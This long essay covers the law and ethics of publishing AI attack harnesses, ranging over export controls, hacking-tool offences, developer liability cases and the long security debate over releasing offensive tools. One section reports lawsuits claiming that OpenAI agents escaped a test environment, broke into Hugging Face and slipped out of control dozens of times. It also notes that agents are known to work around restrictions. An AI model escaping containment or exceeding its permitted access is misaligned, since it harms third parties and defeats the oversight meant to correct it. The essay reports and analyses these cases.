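FinFisher, based in Munich, sold a similar product. In 2019 four organisations, including Reporters Without Borders, filed a criminal complaint accusing it of exporting spyware to Turkey without a licence. Investigators searched its offices in 2020, and it filed for insolvency in 2022 after prosecutors seized its accounts. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers over the alleged exports.

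A licence requirement helped the prosecutors because they could base the charges on an unlicensed sale and did not have to show that the managers had taken part in spying on anyone. Such a requirement is useful against a company with an office, a bank account and contracts. Neither case shows that governments ended up with less spyware, since they could buy it from another seller.

NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, was one such seller. Israel is not a member of Wassenaar, and its controls on intrusion software are less strict than those the members agreed in 2013. In 2021, journalists revealed that several EU governments had apparently used NSO's products, and a committee of the European Parliament found in 2023 that some uses of Pegasus had violated EU law. The EU's export controls could do little about this because those governments were importing the spyware.

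Korzak draws three lessons from the Wassenaar experience. Export officials, who used to weigh trade against security, now also have to consider human rights and the needs of people who defend networks. Disputes over the intrusion-software controls delayed international progress for years. The controls also had limited reach from the start, because they covered few products, bound few countries and depended on each member's implementation. Companies could avoid licences by moving their offices. She concludes that states should use several measures together, and points to American sanctions on spyware companies and visa restrictions on people involved in the spyware trade.

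Governments are still interested in export controls, however. France and Britain started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools, and it produced a voluntary code of practice for states in April 2025. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) aims to clarify how the code's supporters can apply export controls to such tools. This interest seems reasonable given the FinFisher case, as long as nobody expects the controls to do more than restrain established vendors in the countries that enforce them.

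### What carries over to agent harnesses

A rule that describes a harness by its techniques is likely to affect defenders first. Wassenaar's members had to renegotiate the intrusion-software controls in 2016 and 2017 after defenders objected, and the amended entries still cover some penetration-testing tools. A rule on harnesses that "can find and exploit vulnerabilities" would be even broader, because general coding harnesses can do this too.

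The American knowledge test is a better model for anyone who has customers. It concerns the system owner's permission, which matters most, and it doesn't need a perfect definition of the tool. A company that sells or hosts a harness could ask customers what they intend to test, and it would often have some reason to know if their answers were false.

Someone who publishes a free harness cannot use that test, because export licensing needs a seller, a buyer and a border. Anyone can download from a public repository without giving a name, and there is no seller to refuse them. Often the border doesn't matter either, since an extortionist may live in the same country as the hospital he attacks. The scale also differs, as BIS expected 170 extra licence applications a year, while people downloaded the Villager harness about 10,000 times in two months. Villager's developers are also in China, which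 is outside the Arrangement.

The exemption for published code may discourage authors from vetting recipients. An author who posts an attack harness for everyone is exempt. If she instead gives it only to testers whose identity she has checked, and forbids them to pass it on, the harness does not count as "published" because she has restricted its further dissemination. She may then need a licence to send it to a tester abroad. A government that wants authors to release dangerous harnesses only to vetted recipients would have to change this rule first.

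## When an author answers for another person's misuse

Free code is exempt from most export controls, but criminal and civil law have no similar exemption. An extortionist who uses a free harness to steal a hospital's patient files commits several crimes. Whether the harness's author has also committed a crime, or owes the hospital money, depends largely on what the author intended, knew or should have realised.

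### Four states of mind

Laws on toolmakers mainly use four tests, listed here from the hardest to prove to the easiest:

- Purpose: the author wants someone to commit a crime with the harness. Few authors admit this, so prosecutors infer it from evidence such as advertising and private messages.
- Knowledge: the author is aware that a user is committing a crime or is about to.
- Belief that misuse is likely: the author expects misuse without being certain of it, and may sincerely regret it.
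- Carelessness: the author did not take precautions that a reasonable person would have taken. She may never have thought about misuse at all.

A knowledge standard is hard to apply to a public repository. An author rarely knows that a particular downloader plans to attack a particular hospital, but she may well know that some of her users are criminals. The developers of HexStrike AI and Strix can read in Google's reports that suspected spies have used their harnesses. If that general knowledge were enough for a conviction, maintaining almost any popular security tool would be a crime. Most lawmakers avoid this result by requiring purpose, or by covering only tools designed for crime.

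### The Budapest Convention

The main treaty on computer crime is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, which opened for signature in Budapest in 2001. About 80 countries have joined it. Article 6 requires them to criminalise making, selling or distributing certain hacking tools, although they can opt out of most of the article.

An author commits the offence only if three conditions hold. The program must be "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or computer systems. The author must intend someone to use it for one of those crimes. She must also act "without right". A separate paragraph confirms that the article does not cover tools for "authorised testing".

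Giving the code away doesn't exempt an author from Article 6, which also covers "making available". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2001) interprets this as putting a tool online for others to use, which includes publishing it in a public repository.

The report also explains the word "primarily". The drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors could almost never prove that. They also rejected covering every tool with intent as the only limit. As a compromise, they chose a test based on the tool's objective design, which they expected would usually exclude dual-use devices.

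A harness for penetration testing should pass this test easily, and so should a general coding harness, even if it can do much the same work. A fork of the testing harness would probably fail if someone added modules that estimate the value of stolen files and write ransom notes, because that person would have "adapted" the program for crime.

Even then, prosecutors would have to prove the author's intent. In 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. The researchers built the program to do what criminals do, but they wanted to study the threat and did not intend anyone to extort money with it.

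### Belief is enough in the United Kingdom

British law goes further. The *Police and Justice Act 2006* added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act, with a maximum sentence of two years. Under the current text (*Computer misuse offences*), an author commits an offence by making or supplying an article "intending it to be used" for a computer crime, or by supplying one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way.

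Neither offence requires the article to have been designed for crime. An honest author who publishes a testing harness and expects criminals to use it could fall within the wording of the belief offence.

An author's liability depends largely on what "likely" means. Suppose 10,000 people download a harness and the author believes that 50 of them are criminals. Any single copy is then very unlikely to be used in a crime, but at least one copy almost certainly will be. The Act doesn't specify whether "likely" applies to each copy or to the harness as a whole. Applying it to the harness as a whole would make most people who publish well-known security tools criminals, so a court would probably look for a narrower meaning.

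For now, authors depend on prosecutors' restraint. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, reminds its lawyers that some programs have a dual use. When the CPS first issued guidance on section 3A, the Computer Crime Research Center reported that prosecutors should ask whether a tool has a legitimate purpose, is widely installed and is sold commercially. They also have to establish criminal intent.

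Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, objected that the question about commercial sale doesn't account for the many programs that are free. His objection applies to nearly every harness in this field. The question about installations also puts a new project at a disadvantage, because it has no users on the day its author publishes it.

The guidance also suggests looking at how much thought a supplier gave to who would use the tool, and contrasts sending it to a vetted list of security professionals with posting it openly. This is a reasonable way to judge someone's beliefs, but open-source authors always post openly. The test also favors restricting a tool to vetted recipients, which can make the author lose her exemption under American export rules.

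British prosecutors have used computer-misuse law against people whose customers were plainly criminals. In 2018 a London court sentenced Goncalo Esteves to two years in prison. He sold programs that disguised malware and ran a website where buyers could check whether antivirus products would detect it. The service probably had few honest customers. Nobody appears to have faced a section 3A charge for publishing a free penetration-testing harness in good faith.

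### Germany's dual-use ruling

Germany implemented the convention in 2007 with section 202c of its criminal code. It covers anyone who prepares certain computer crimes by making or distributing programs "whose purpose is the commission of such an act". The section omits the convention's qualifier "primarily", and German security firms feared that it would make their everyday tools illegal.

A security company's director, an academic and a computer user challenged the section in the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court rejected their complaints as inadmissible because the section did not put them at real risk of prosecution. Even so, the security industry got most of what it wanted from the court's reasoning.

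The court held that dual-use tools fall outside the section, because a program isn't covered merely for being suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. Its developer must have written or modified it intending it to be used for crime, and there must be some outward sign of that intention, which could be in the program itself or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal use.

Outright malware can fall within the German offence, which requires an intention to prepare a crime. A tester who obtains malware to check a client's defences, with the client's consent, lacks that intention. But the court warned that the risk of prosecution begins once he passes the malware to people he can't assume are trustworthy. Anyone can download from a public repository, so a German author who bundles working malware with a harness takes a greater risk than one whose harness calls ordinary scanners.

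The German approach suits harness authors better than the British one. It protects an author who expects misuse but doesn't want it, and it lets prosecutors use advertising as evidence without making a README decisive. Under the AI Act, a README can be decisive. Writing "authorised testing only" in the README would not help an author whose code and sales messages both indicated a criminal purpose.

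### The author of NanoCore

The United States has no general federal crime of publishing a hacking tool. Prosecutors instead charge a tool's author with aiding users' crimes or conspiring with those users, which normally requires proof that the author meant to help.

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling other computers remotely. System administrators use such programs for repairs. NanoCore could also steal passwords, record keystrokes and switch on a webcam without the owner noticing. Huddleston sold it for about $25, and criminals used it to infect or try to infect more than 100,000 computers.

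At first he argued in his defence that he had written a cheap administration tool and that other people had abused it. He had some evidence for this, since he had told buyers not to use NanoCore for hacking and had cancelled the licences of some who did.

In July 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, and in February 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison. Because of the plea, no court decided whether selling NanoCore was itself a crime. The conviction rested on his admission that he intended some customers to use his products maliciously.

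Other facts made that admission believable, and would have been difficult to explain to a jury:

- He advertised and sold NanoCore on HackForums, where many members openly discussed breaking into other people's computers.
- Several of its features were most useful to someone hiding from the computer's owner.
- He also ran Net Seal, a licensing service that another programmer, Zachary Shames, used to sell a program for secretly recording keystrokes. Shames had about 3,000 customers, who infected 16,000 computers.

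The help he gave Shames is particularly damaging evidence, because Shames was an identifiable person with an obviously criminal product. NanoCore's features alone would have been weaker evidence, since legitimate remote-access tools have many of them.

Colton Grubbs, who wrote a similar program called LuminosityLink, was sentenced to 30 months in prison later in 2018. He too had described his program as a tool for administrators, but he admitted knowing that many of his more than 6,000 customers used it on people without their consent. He emphasised in his advertising that buyers could install it without the victim noticing and that it could stop security software from detecting and removing it.

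A typical harness author differs from both men in ways that help her. She publishes on a mainstream site, earns nothing from criminals and doesn't know who they are. But she may have a public page for bug reports and questions. If a user writes there that he can't get past a particular hospital's firewall, and he plainly has no permission to try, answering him would put her at much greater legal risk than publishing the code did.

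### Roman Storm and the service that kept running

The prosecution of Roman Storm tests how far the government can hold a developer responsible for misuse when he has less contact with his users. Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a system that mixes people's cryptocurrency so outsiders can't easily trace it. Prosecutors say criminals, including North Korean hackers, laundered more than $1 billion through it.

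Nobody could change the core code after 2020, which was central to Storm's defence. Prosecutors replied that he and his partners still ran the website most people used to reach the system, profited from it and continued after learning about the stolen money.

In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade US sanctions, DL News reports in *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*.

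The case is still open. Storm asked the judge to acquit him, and she heard arguments in April 2026. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), she had not decided by late August, when she moved the retrial on the two unresolved charges to 26 April 2027. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for cryptocurrency software developers, notes that unless the judge overturns his conviction, he must still be sentenced on it whatever happens to those charges. The conviction carries up to five years in prison.

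Roman Storm's conviction rests on a law about businesses that move money, and prosecutors relied on a part of it that covers funds the defendant knows come from crime. Federal law has no matching offence for software that helps people break into computers. The group therefore overstates the conviction's reach when it warns that upholding it would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse (quoted in Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*).

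The laundering charge could matter more to harness authors. A conviction would suggest that a developer can join a conspiracy with strangers by maintaining a service he knows they use for crime. But the government's case depends heavily on what Storm kept running. That makes him much more like someone who hosts a harness for paying customers and ignores reports of attacks than an author who publishes one and has no further role.

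Political opinion has moved in developers' favour. A senior Justice Department official said in August 2025 that merely writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime. Crypto Valley Journal reports that members of both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect developers from prosecution. But a later administration could abandon the department's policy, and the bill will have no legal force unless Congress passes it.

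### Gun makers and the limits of aiding

Victims can also sue. If a hospital can't find the extortionist or can't collect money from him, its lawyers may consider suing whoever wrote his tools. One possible claim is that the author aided and abetted the attack.

The Supreme Court made this kind of claim harder in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued American gun makers, arguing that they knew certain dealers were selling to traffickers who supplied Mexican drug cartels. It also complained that the companies did not supervise their dealers and designed some guns to appeal to cartel members.

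All nine justices ruled for the gun makers. Justice Kagan wrote that a person aids a crime only if he takes part in it as something he wants to bring about. Selling to everyone on the same terms, while knowing some buyers will break the law, is closer to indifference. Failing to police dealers did not amount to aiding either, and the designs that supposedly attracted cartels also appealed to millions of lawful customers.

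A harness author could make much the same argument. It counted in the gun makers' favour that they were removed from the dealers, because they sold to independent distributors who supplied them. The author has no relationship with the extortionist either, beyond letting him download what everyone else can. Under this reasoning, general knowledge that criminals use the harness is not enough to make her answer for their misuse, even if she could have done more to stop them.

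A supplier who goes further could still be liable under the ruling. Justice Kagan contrasted Mexico's complaint with a 1943 case in which a drug company sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed and encouraged him to buy more. A harness author would more closely resemble that company if she tailored features for a user she knew was an extortionist.

The decision applied the federal rule on aiding, but state courts can use their own rules. The gun makers also relied on a 2005 federal law that protects them from most lawsuits over criminals' use of their products. No such law protects software authors, so a hospital that can't prove aiding can still try to prove carelessness.

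### What a careful author would have done

In American law, a victim of an author's carelessness can sue for negligence, but must show that the author owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. California's general rule, as summarised by its Senate Judiciary Committee, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill".

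The main obstacle is duty, because people usually have no obligation to stop strangers from committing crimes. The hospital would reply that it is suing the author for creating a danger she could easily have foreseen, not for failing to control the extortionist. California's broad rule supports that argument, but New York law is less favorable. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty to market and distribute their products more carefully.

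The hospital would then need to identify a precaution that a reasonable author would have taken and that would have made a difference. An obvious one is a check that the user has the network owner's permission, but an extortionist could answer it falsely or delete it. If he could have carried out the same attack with an ordinary coding harness, the author can also argue that her carelessness did not cause the harm.

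The type of loss matters too. Many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial harm. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied that rule to businesses that lost income because of a gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. A ransom payment and a week of lost revenue would probably fall under the same rule. A patient injured because the attack delayed an operation would have a better claim than the hospital.

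Negligence is a better fit when an unsafe default hurts people through an honest operator's harness. Suppose the hobbyist's agent leaks a friend's medical letters because the author left sandboxing off by default despite repeated warnings. Turning it on would have taken little effort and prevented the leak, and the hobbyist had no wish to disable it. Unlike the hobbyist, the friend never accepted the licence that disclaims liability. The friend would still have to prove a recoverable loss, and most unpaid authors couldn't pay much compensation anyway. That may be one reason there seems to be no reported American case holding a free software author liable in negligence for a stranger's hacking.

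Negligence law also demands only reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. An author who chose sensible defaults would owe nothing for an accident those defaults failed to prevent, and the victim would bear the loss unless someone else was at fault. Making authors pay regardless of care would solve that problem for victims, but few volunteers would keep publishing under that rule.

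### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts may soon have to decide who is responsible when an agent breaks the law without anyone telling it to. On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over agents that escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the lawsuit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for its rogue systems.

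LASST argues that OpenAI itself broke California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes it "to be accessed". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the main steps of the argument are that OpenAI ran the agents without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, that it had some warning, since it took a compromised part of the test system offline on 5 July, and that it resumed testing two days later.

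LASST relies on California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect in January, to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. In a letter from the University of San Diego (2025), the bill's supporters said it clarified what even its opponents thought the law should be.

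OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". One weak point is that LASST wasn't the victim. Hugging Face isn't a party, so LASST has to show an injury of its own, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the attack. It is seeking a court order against further break-ins, not damages.

California's attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, announced in November, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

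Another suit that month, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. LASST's founder is one of the lawyers. All three cases are at an early stage, and a court could reject any of these theories.

### How far the reasoning reaches an author who runs nothing

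OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents, switched off the filters and could have stopped the test. A volunteer who publishes a harness does none of this. If someone else's agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the agent's operator, not the volunteer, accessed them or caused the agent to do so.

Another part of the same California law is closer to what an author does, because it covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission provides or assists in providing a means of accessing" a computer illegally. A harness could be such a means, but an author who knows only that some stranger might misuse it has a good argument that she did not knowingly provide the means for a particular attack. Holding her liable would also make the author of almost any network scanner liable.

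Section 1714.46 could apply to a harness's author, because she may have "developed" the AI, and to someone who forks the harness, because they may have "modified" it. As under the EU's AI Act, she could reply that a harness with no model isn't an AI, since California's definition also requires a system that can infer outputs from its input. She might not need that reply, because the section rules out only one defence. Her main defence is that the operator chose the model, the access and the task, and the section expressly allows such evidence about causation and other people's fault.

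A plaintiff could also use the attorney general's foreseeability argument, that a developer is responsible for predictable harm from its own choices, against a harness author. An author would be most exposed if they knew from published incidents that agents work around restrictions and still shipped a harness with full access and no approval step. Even then, a court would have to extend the argument from a company that created and ran the dangerous system to someone who supplied one part of it. The unfair-competition claims also concern business practices, so they fit a company that sells or hosts a harness much better than an unpaid volunteer.

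Lawyers disagree about how well existing law covers even the AI companies. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that liability could control agents, but only after three legal changes. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) sees essential gaps, especially for model developers. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House nevertheless wants to rely on lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe. That policy would put little pressure on people who write free harnesses, because plaintiffs have few clear claims against them and little money to win.

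### Three authors of the same harness

Suppose three people each publish the same free security harness. It scans networks, chooses exploits and delivers them in a form that antivirus software tends to miss. A criminal later uses each author's version to extort money from a hospital.

One author says nothing about misuse, and her README lists only the tools and the installation steps. Another warns users to test only systems whose owners have agreed, and sets the harness to ask users to confirm this before each scan. The third advertises that the harness "gets past every antivirus and leaves no trace".

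| Test | Silent author | Author who warns | Author who advertises evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention and German law | Very unlikely to be guilty | Very unlikely to be guilty | Possibly guilty if the advertising targets criminals |
| UK offence of intending misuse | Very unlikely to be guilty | Very unlikely to be guilty | Possibly guilty |
| UK offence of believing misuse likely | Depends on her actual beliefs | Depends on her actual beliefs | At most risk |
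| US aiding | Very unlikely to be liable | Very unlikely to be liable | Unlikely without encouragement or help for actual crimes |
| US negligence | Weak claim | Weaker claim | Stronger claim, but hard to prove causation |

An author who doesn't mention crime is fairly safe under most of these tests, because silence doesn't show a criminal purpose. But she has little evidence of good faith if a prosecutor finds a private message in which she jokes about who her users are.

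The warning has a small drawback, since it proves that its author thought about misuse. But she could foresee misuse without believing it likely, and the confirmation step is evidence that she tried to prevent it. How much the warning helps her depends on how she behaves afterwards. Huddleston also issued warnings, but they helped him little given the rest of the evidence.

The advertisement is more ambiguous than it looks. Penetration testers also need to get past antivirus software, so commercial testing tools openly advertise this ability. "Leaves no trace" is harder to defend, since testers normally want a record. The same sentence would also mean something different at a conference for security professionals than on a forum where members trade stolen passwords.

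An author's legal position can also change after publication. For example, the hospital's investigators might write to all three authors about the attack, and each might release a new version the next month. In the United States, one more report of misuse by a stranger would probably change little under the law on aiding, although it would make the next attack more foreseeable in a negligence case. In Britain, the new release would be a new act of supply, so a prosecutor could ask what an author who had received the letter believed when she published it.

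## The security profession's dispute over publishing attack tools

The law lets most authors publish an attack harness, so whether they should is mainly a question for their profession. Security researchers had argued about publishing attack tools for decades before anyone connected a language model to a network scanner. In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, Caudill (2020) reduces the dispute to whether it is ethical to release tools that make it easy for attackers to exploit weaknesses they couldn't otherwise use.

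### From SATAN to the quarrel of 2019

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned a network for known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. It ran in a web browser, so using it took little skill. Critics expected a surge in break-ins, and Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over the release. That surge did not happen, and defenders soon had free programs that detected SATAN's scans. But SATAN reported weaknesses without exploiting them.

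Metasploit, which HD Moore started in 2003, is a free collection of exploits with a common interface. The user picks an exploit, separately chooses what it should do once it gets in, and enters the target's address. Testers and criminals no longer had to write or adapt code for every flaw.

The argument intensified again in late 2019, when Andrew Thompson of the security firm Mandiant published an essay against the unrestricted release of "offensive security tools". He accepted that such tools serve the interests of security (quoted in Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*), but objected that "their unrestricted availability is a problem", according to SC Media's *What one threat group's work tells us*. One of the replies, *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), urges researchers to release more such tools.

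### The case for release

Supporters of release argue that attackers already have such tools, that most defenders don't, and that open study makes attacks easier to detect.

There is good evidence that some attackers know about flaws before the public does. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises a study by Bilge and Dumitras, who searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, but the number of attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold after disclosure. Evidently, others wanted to use the flaws besides the few groups that had known about them, so "attackers already have it" can be true of a spy agency without being true of a small-time extortionist.

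The argument about defenders is stronger. Unlike a spy agency, the only IT administrator at a small hospital probably can't write their own tools. *Misconceptions* argues that restricting access would handicap the weakest organisations most. Outsiders also need tools to check what companies claim about their products. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* describes ethical hacking as a "counter proof" to such claims. scriptjunkie (2019), in *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, adds that people without money or connections can learn the trade from shared code and then find work in it.

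The usual example of better detection is Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory. Its author, Benjamin Delpy, published the code after someone stole a copy from him at a conference in Russia. Many security products can now recognise it. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presented a system that converts public exploit code into rules for detecting the same attack in a computer's logs. The study covered 45 flaws, 37 of which already had a published detection rule. For 33 of those, exploit code in Python had been public for a median of 22 days before the first rule appeared. Defenders could have used the code to write a rule during that time, but attackers had access to it too.

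### The case against

Bejtlich, in *Security community tools help intruders*, accepts much of this but still thinks release does harm. Defenders have tried for years to make break-ins more expensive, he writes, but researchers now bear the cost of developing tools that attackers once had to pay for. Publication also spreads a technique from a few top groups, which attack a limited number of targets, to every criminal with an internet connection. It also deprives investigators of a clue, because a tool that anyone can download doesn't identify its user.

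Many defenders can't respond in time. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers group published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, including EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. *Misconceptions* counts this as a success for openness, since it let well-run organisations protect themselves before the attacks. But Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, and in May the WannaCry ransomware still used EternalBlue to disrupt hospitals across England. Only organisations with staff who could install a fix within weeks benefited. However, the leak also weakens the case for secrecy, because even an intelligence agency had failed to keep its tools secret.

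Researchers who publish attack tools also suffer almost none of the resulting harm, which falls on the victims of attacks. A popular tool may bring its author a reputation, conference invitations and perhaps a better job. Someone with more to lose may decide not to publish. A Santa Clara University case study describes Meatpistol, a tool built by two members of Salesforce's security team that cut the time needed to create new malware from days to seconds. The two planned to make the code public, but a Salesforce executive stopped them just before they were due to present the tool at a conference.

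This last argument is less decisive than it sounds, because authors don't receive most of the benefits of publishing either. Nobody pays a volunteer when a hospital in another country uses his scanner to find and fix a vulnerability. The argument is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to authors, but it doesn't show that they publish too much.

### The tools that attackers adopted

For most of its history, the dispute relied on anecdotes. In 2020, Paul Litvak of the Israeli security firm Intezer tried to supply data by mapping which attackers had used which public tools.

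In *The OST map*, Litvak explains that he compiled leading open-source projects with many different settings to generate the machine-code patterns each could produce. He then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports.

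Attackers ranging from ordinary criminals to government spies used the published tools. They most often adopted tools for controlling a computer remotely and libraries for memory injection, which runs code inside another program so that it is harder to notice. Litvak sorted the attackers into three groups. The least skilled pasted in code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that gave them away. The middle group, mainly professional criminals, could adapt the code to their own needs. The most advanced blended public tools into their own or used them selectively. Turla, a state-linked group, made its first break-in with Metasploit so that if the attack failed, investigators would find only a tool that anybody might have used, which supports Bejtlich's point about lost clues.

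ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) reports two exceptions. Attackers seldom used public tools for stealing credentials, probably because underground forums sold better ones. They also rarely used tools with complex features that required deeper understanding, however powerful those tools were. Litvak therefore suggested that researchers make their tools harder to use, or at least give them odd default values that defenders can recognise. For instance, the network login tickets that Mimikatz can forge stay valid for ten years by default, which is conspicuously long.

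The map shows that public tools save many attackers some work. It can't show how many attacks would have failed without them, because a gang that lost one free library might have written or bought another. Litvak didn't measure the benefits to defenders either, although he found one himself. Intezer discovered malware from the North Korean group Lazarus, which antivirus products had almost entirely missed, by searching for code from a public injection library. He told The Daily Swig that he had doubts about the benefits of the all-in-one tools for controlling victims' machines, and that hard data on benefits was still missing.

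### Do attacks follow the code?

*Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, a 2021 study by the research firm Cyentia Institute, compared flaws whose exploit code appeared before the software maker's patch with flaws whose patch came first. It covered almost 60,000 flaws disclosed between 2017 and 2020, using records of how quickly nearly 500 organisations fixed them and data on attacks.

Defenders fixed flaws and detected attacks more slowly when exploit code came out before the patch, which counts against the claim that early release helps them. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix these flaws, compared with 53 when the patch came first. Detection signatures took a median of 27 days instead of four, according to SC Media. Attacks came an average of 98 days earlier. Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as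 those without.

The Cyentia Institute concludes that publishing an exploit before the patch harms defenders. That is probably right, but the evidence is less certain than the figures suggest. An easily exploited flaw in popular software attracts both researchers and criminals, so exploit code and attacks would tend to appear together even if one didn't cause the other. Cyentia's first *Prioritization to Prediction* report offers stronger evidence of causation, a before-and-after comparison in which detected attacks rose five-fold once exploit code came out, although detection may also have improved at that moment. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that about two thirds of observed exploitation involved no known public exploit code, partly because some attacks don't need any.

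Most researchers already accept a compromise on individual flaws. They report a flaw privately, give the software's maker time to fix it, and then publish. Google's Project Zero, for example, allows 90 days for a patch and then normally waits another 30 so users can install it. Harness authors can't easily do the same because a harness doesn't target one flaw in one product, so there is no single company to warn and no patch to wait for.

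### Cobalt Strike and vetted customers

Instead of releasing a tool openly, a developer can sell it only to vetted customers. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for imitating an attacker who is already inside a network, has been sold that way for years. Its main component, Beacon, hides on a computer and runs commands sent from the tester's server. SC Media reported that a one-year licence cost $3,500.

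Criminals got hold of Cobalt Strike anyway, and have used old and unlicensed copies since at least 2016, according to Security Boulevard's *Chinese-Made Villager AI Pentest Tool Raises Cobalt Strike-Like Concerns*. *Misconceptions* claims that by 2019 most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running cracked versions. In 2020, Recorded Future, a security firm, found unaltered copies of Cobalt Strike on 13.5% of the servers it identified as controlling malware or attack tools, though some of those copies may have belonged to honest testers.

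Fortra, the owner of Cobalt Strike, could still act against unauthorised copies. In March 2023 an American federal court allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, to disrupt servers that ran such copies. Their claims relied partly on copyright. In June 2024, in an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency and coordinated by Europol, police reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, which had taken down 593 of them by the end of the week. Fortra later said the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% over two years.

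That is an impressive fall, though the figure is the company's own. It doesn't show that attacks fell, because criminals could switch to similar free programs, such as Sliver and Havoc. Vetting didn't keep the tool from criminals for long, but it gave Fortra a clear distinction between customers and thieves that it could present in court. A developer who releases a harness under the MIT licence has no such distinction to present, because the licence allows everyone, including extortionists, to copy it.

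Vetting customers works better if they never receive a copy of the tool. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected large American firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could repair software before others had a comparable model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these firms with Chinese technology firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, without becoming slower to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, while the number exploited did not change.

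Glasswing's early results support giving defenders a head start, but they cover only a few months, the Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, and Mosk couldn't see whether users installed the fixes. Selective access also hurt independent researchers, who couldn't use the model. Those who had specialised in software from the firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws in it and moved on to other companies' products. Anthropic could limit access because it kept control of the model, but someone who publishes a harness gives up that control.

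### GitHub decides what to host

Most authors upload their code without vetting anyone, so the hosting site's rules matter a great deal. In March 2021 hackers were breaking into organisations around the world through flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server. A researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted exploit code for those flaws on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and GitHub removed it. GitHub said it did so because attackers were actively exploiting a recently disclosed flaw, according to CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*.

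Jang said that his code would push organisations to install the patch. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, agreed that exploit code can have that effect. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary wanted researchers to publish defensive advice based on an exploit but keep the exploit private. Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* objects that removing the code from GitHub deprived defenders of it while attackers went on sharing it in underground forums. Tenable sells tools for finding flaws, so it benefits from public exploit code, but its point about attackers is hard to dispute once a file has been online for even an hour.

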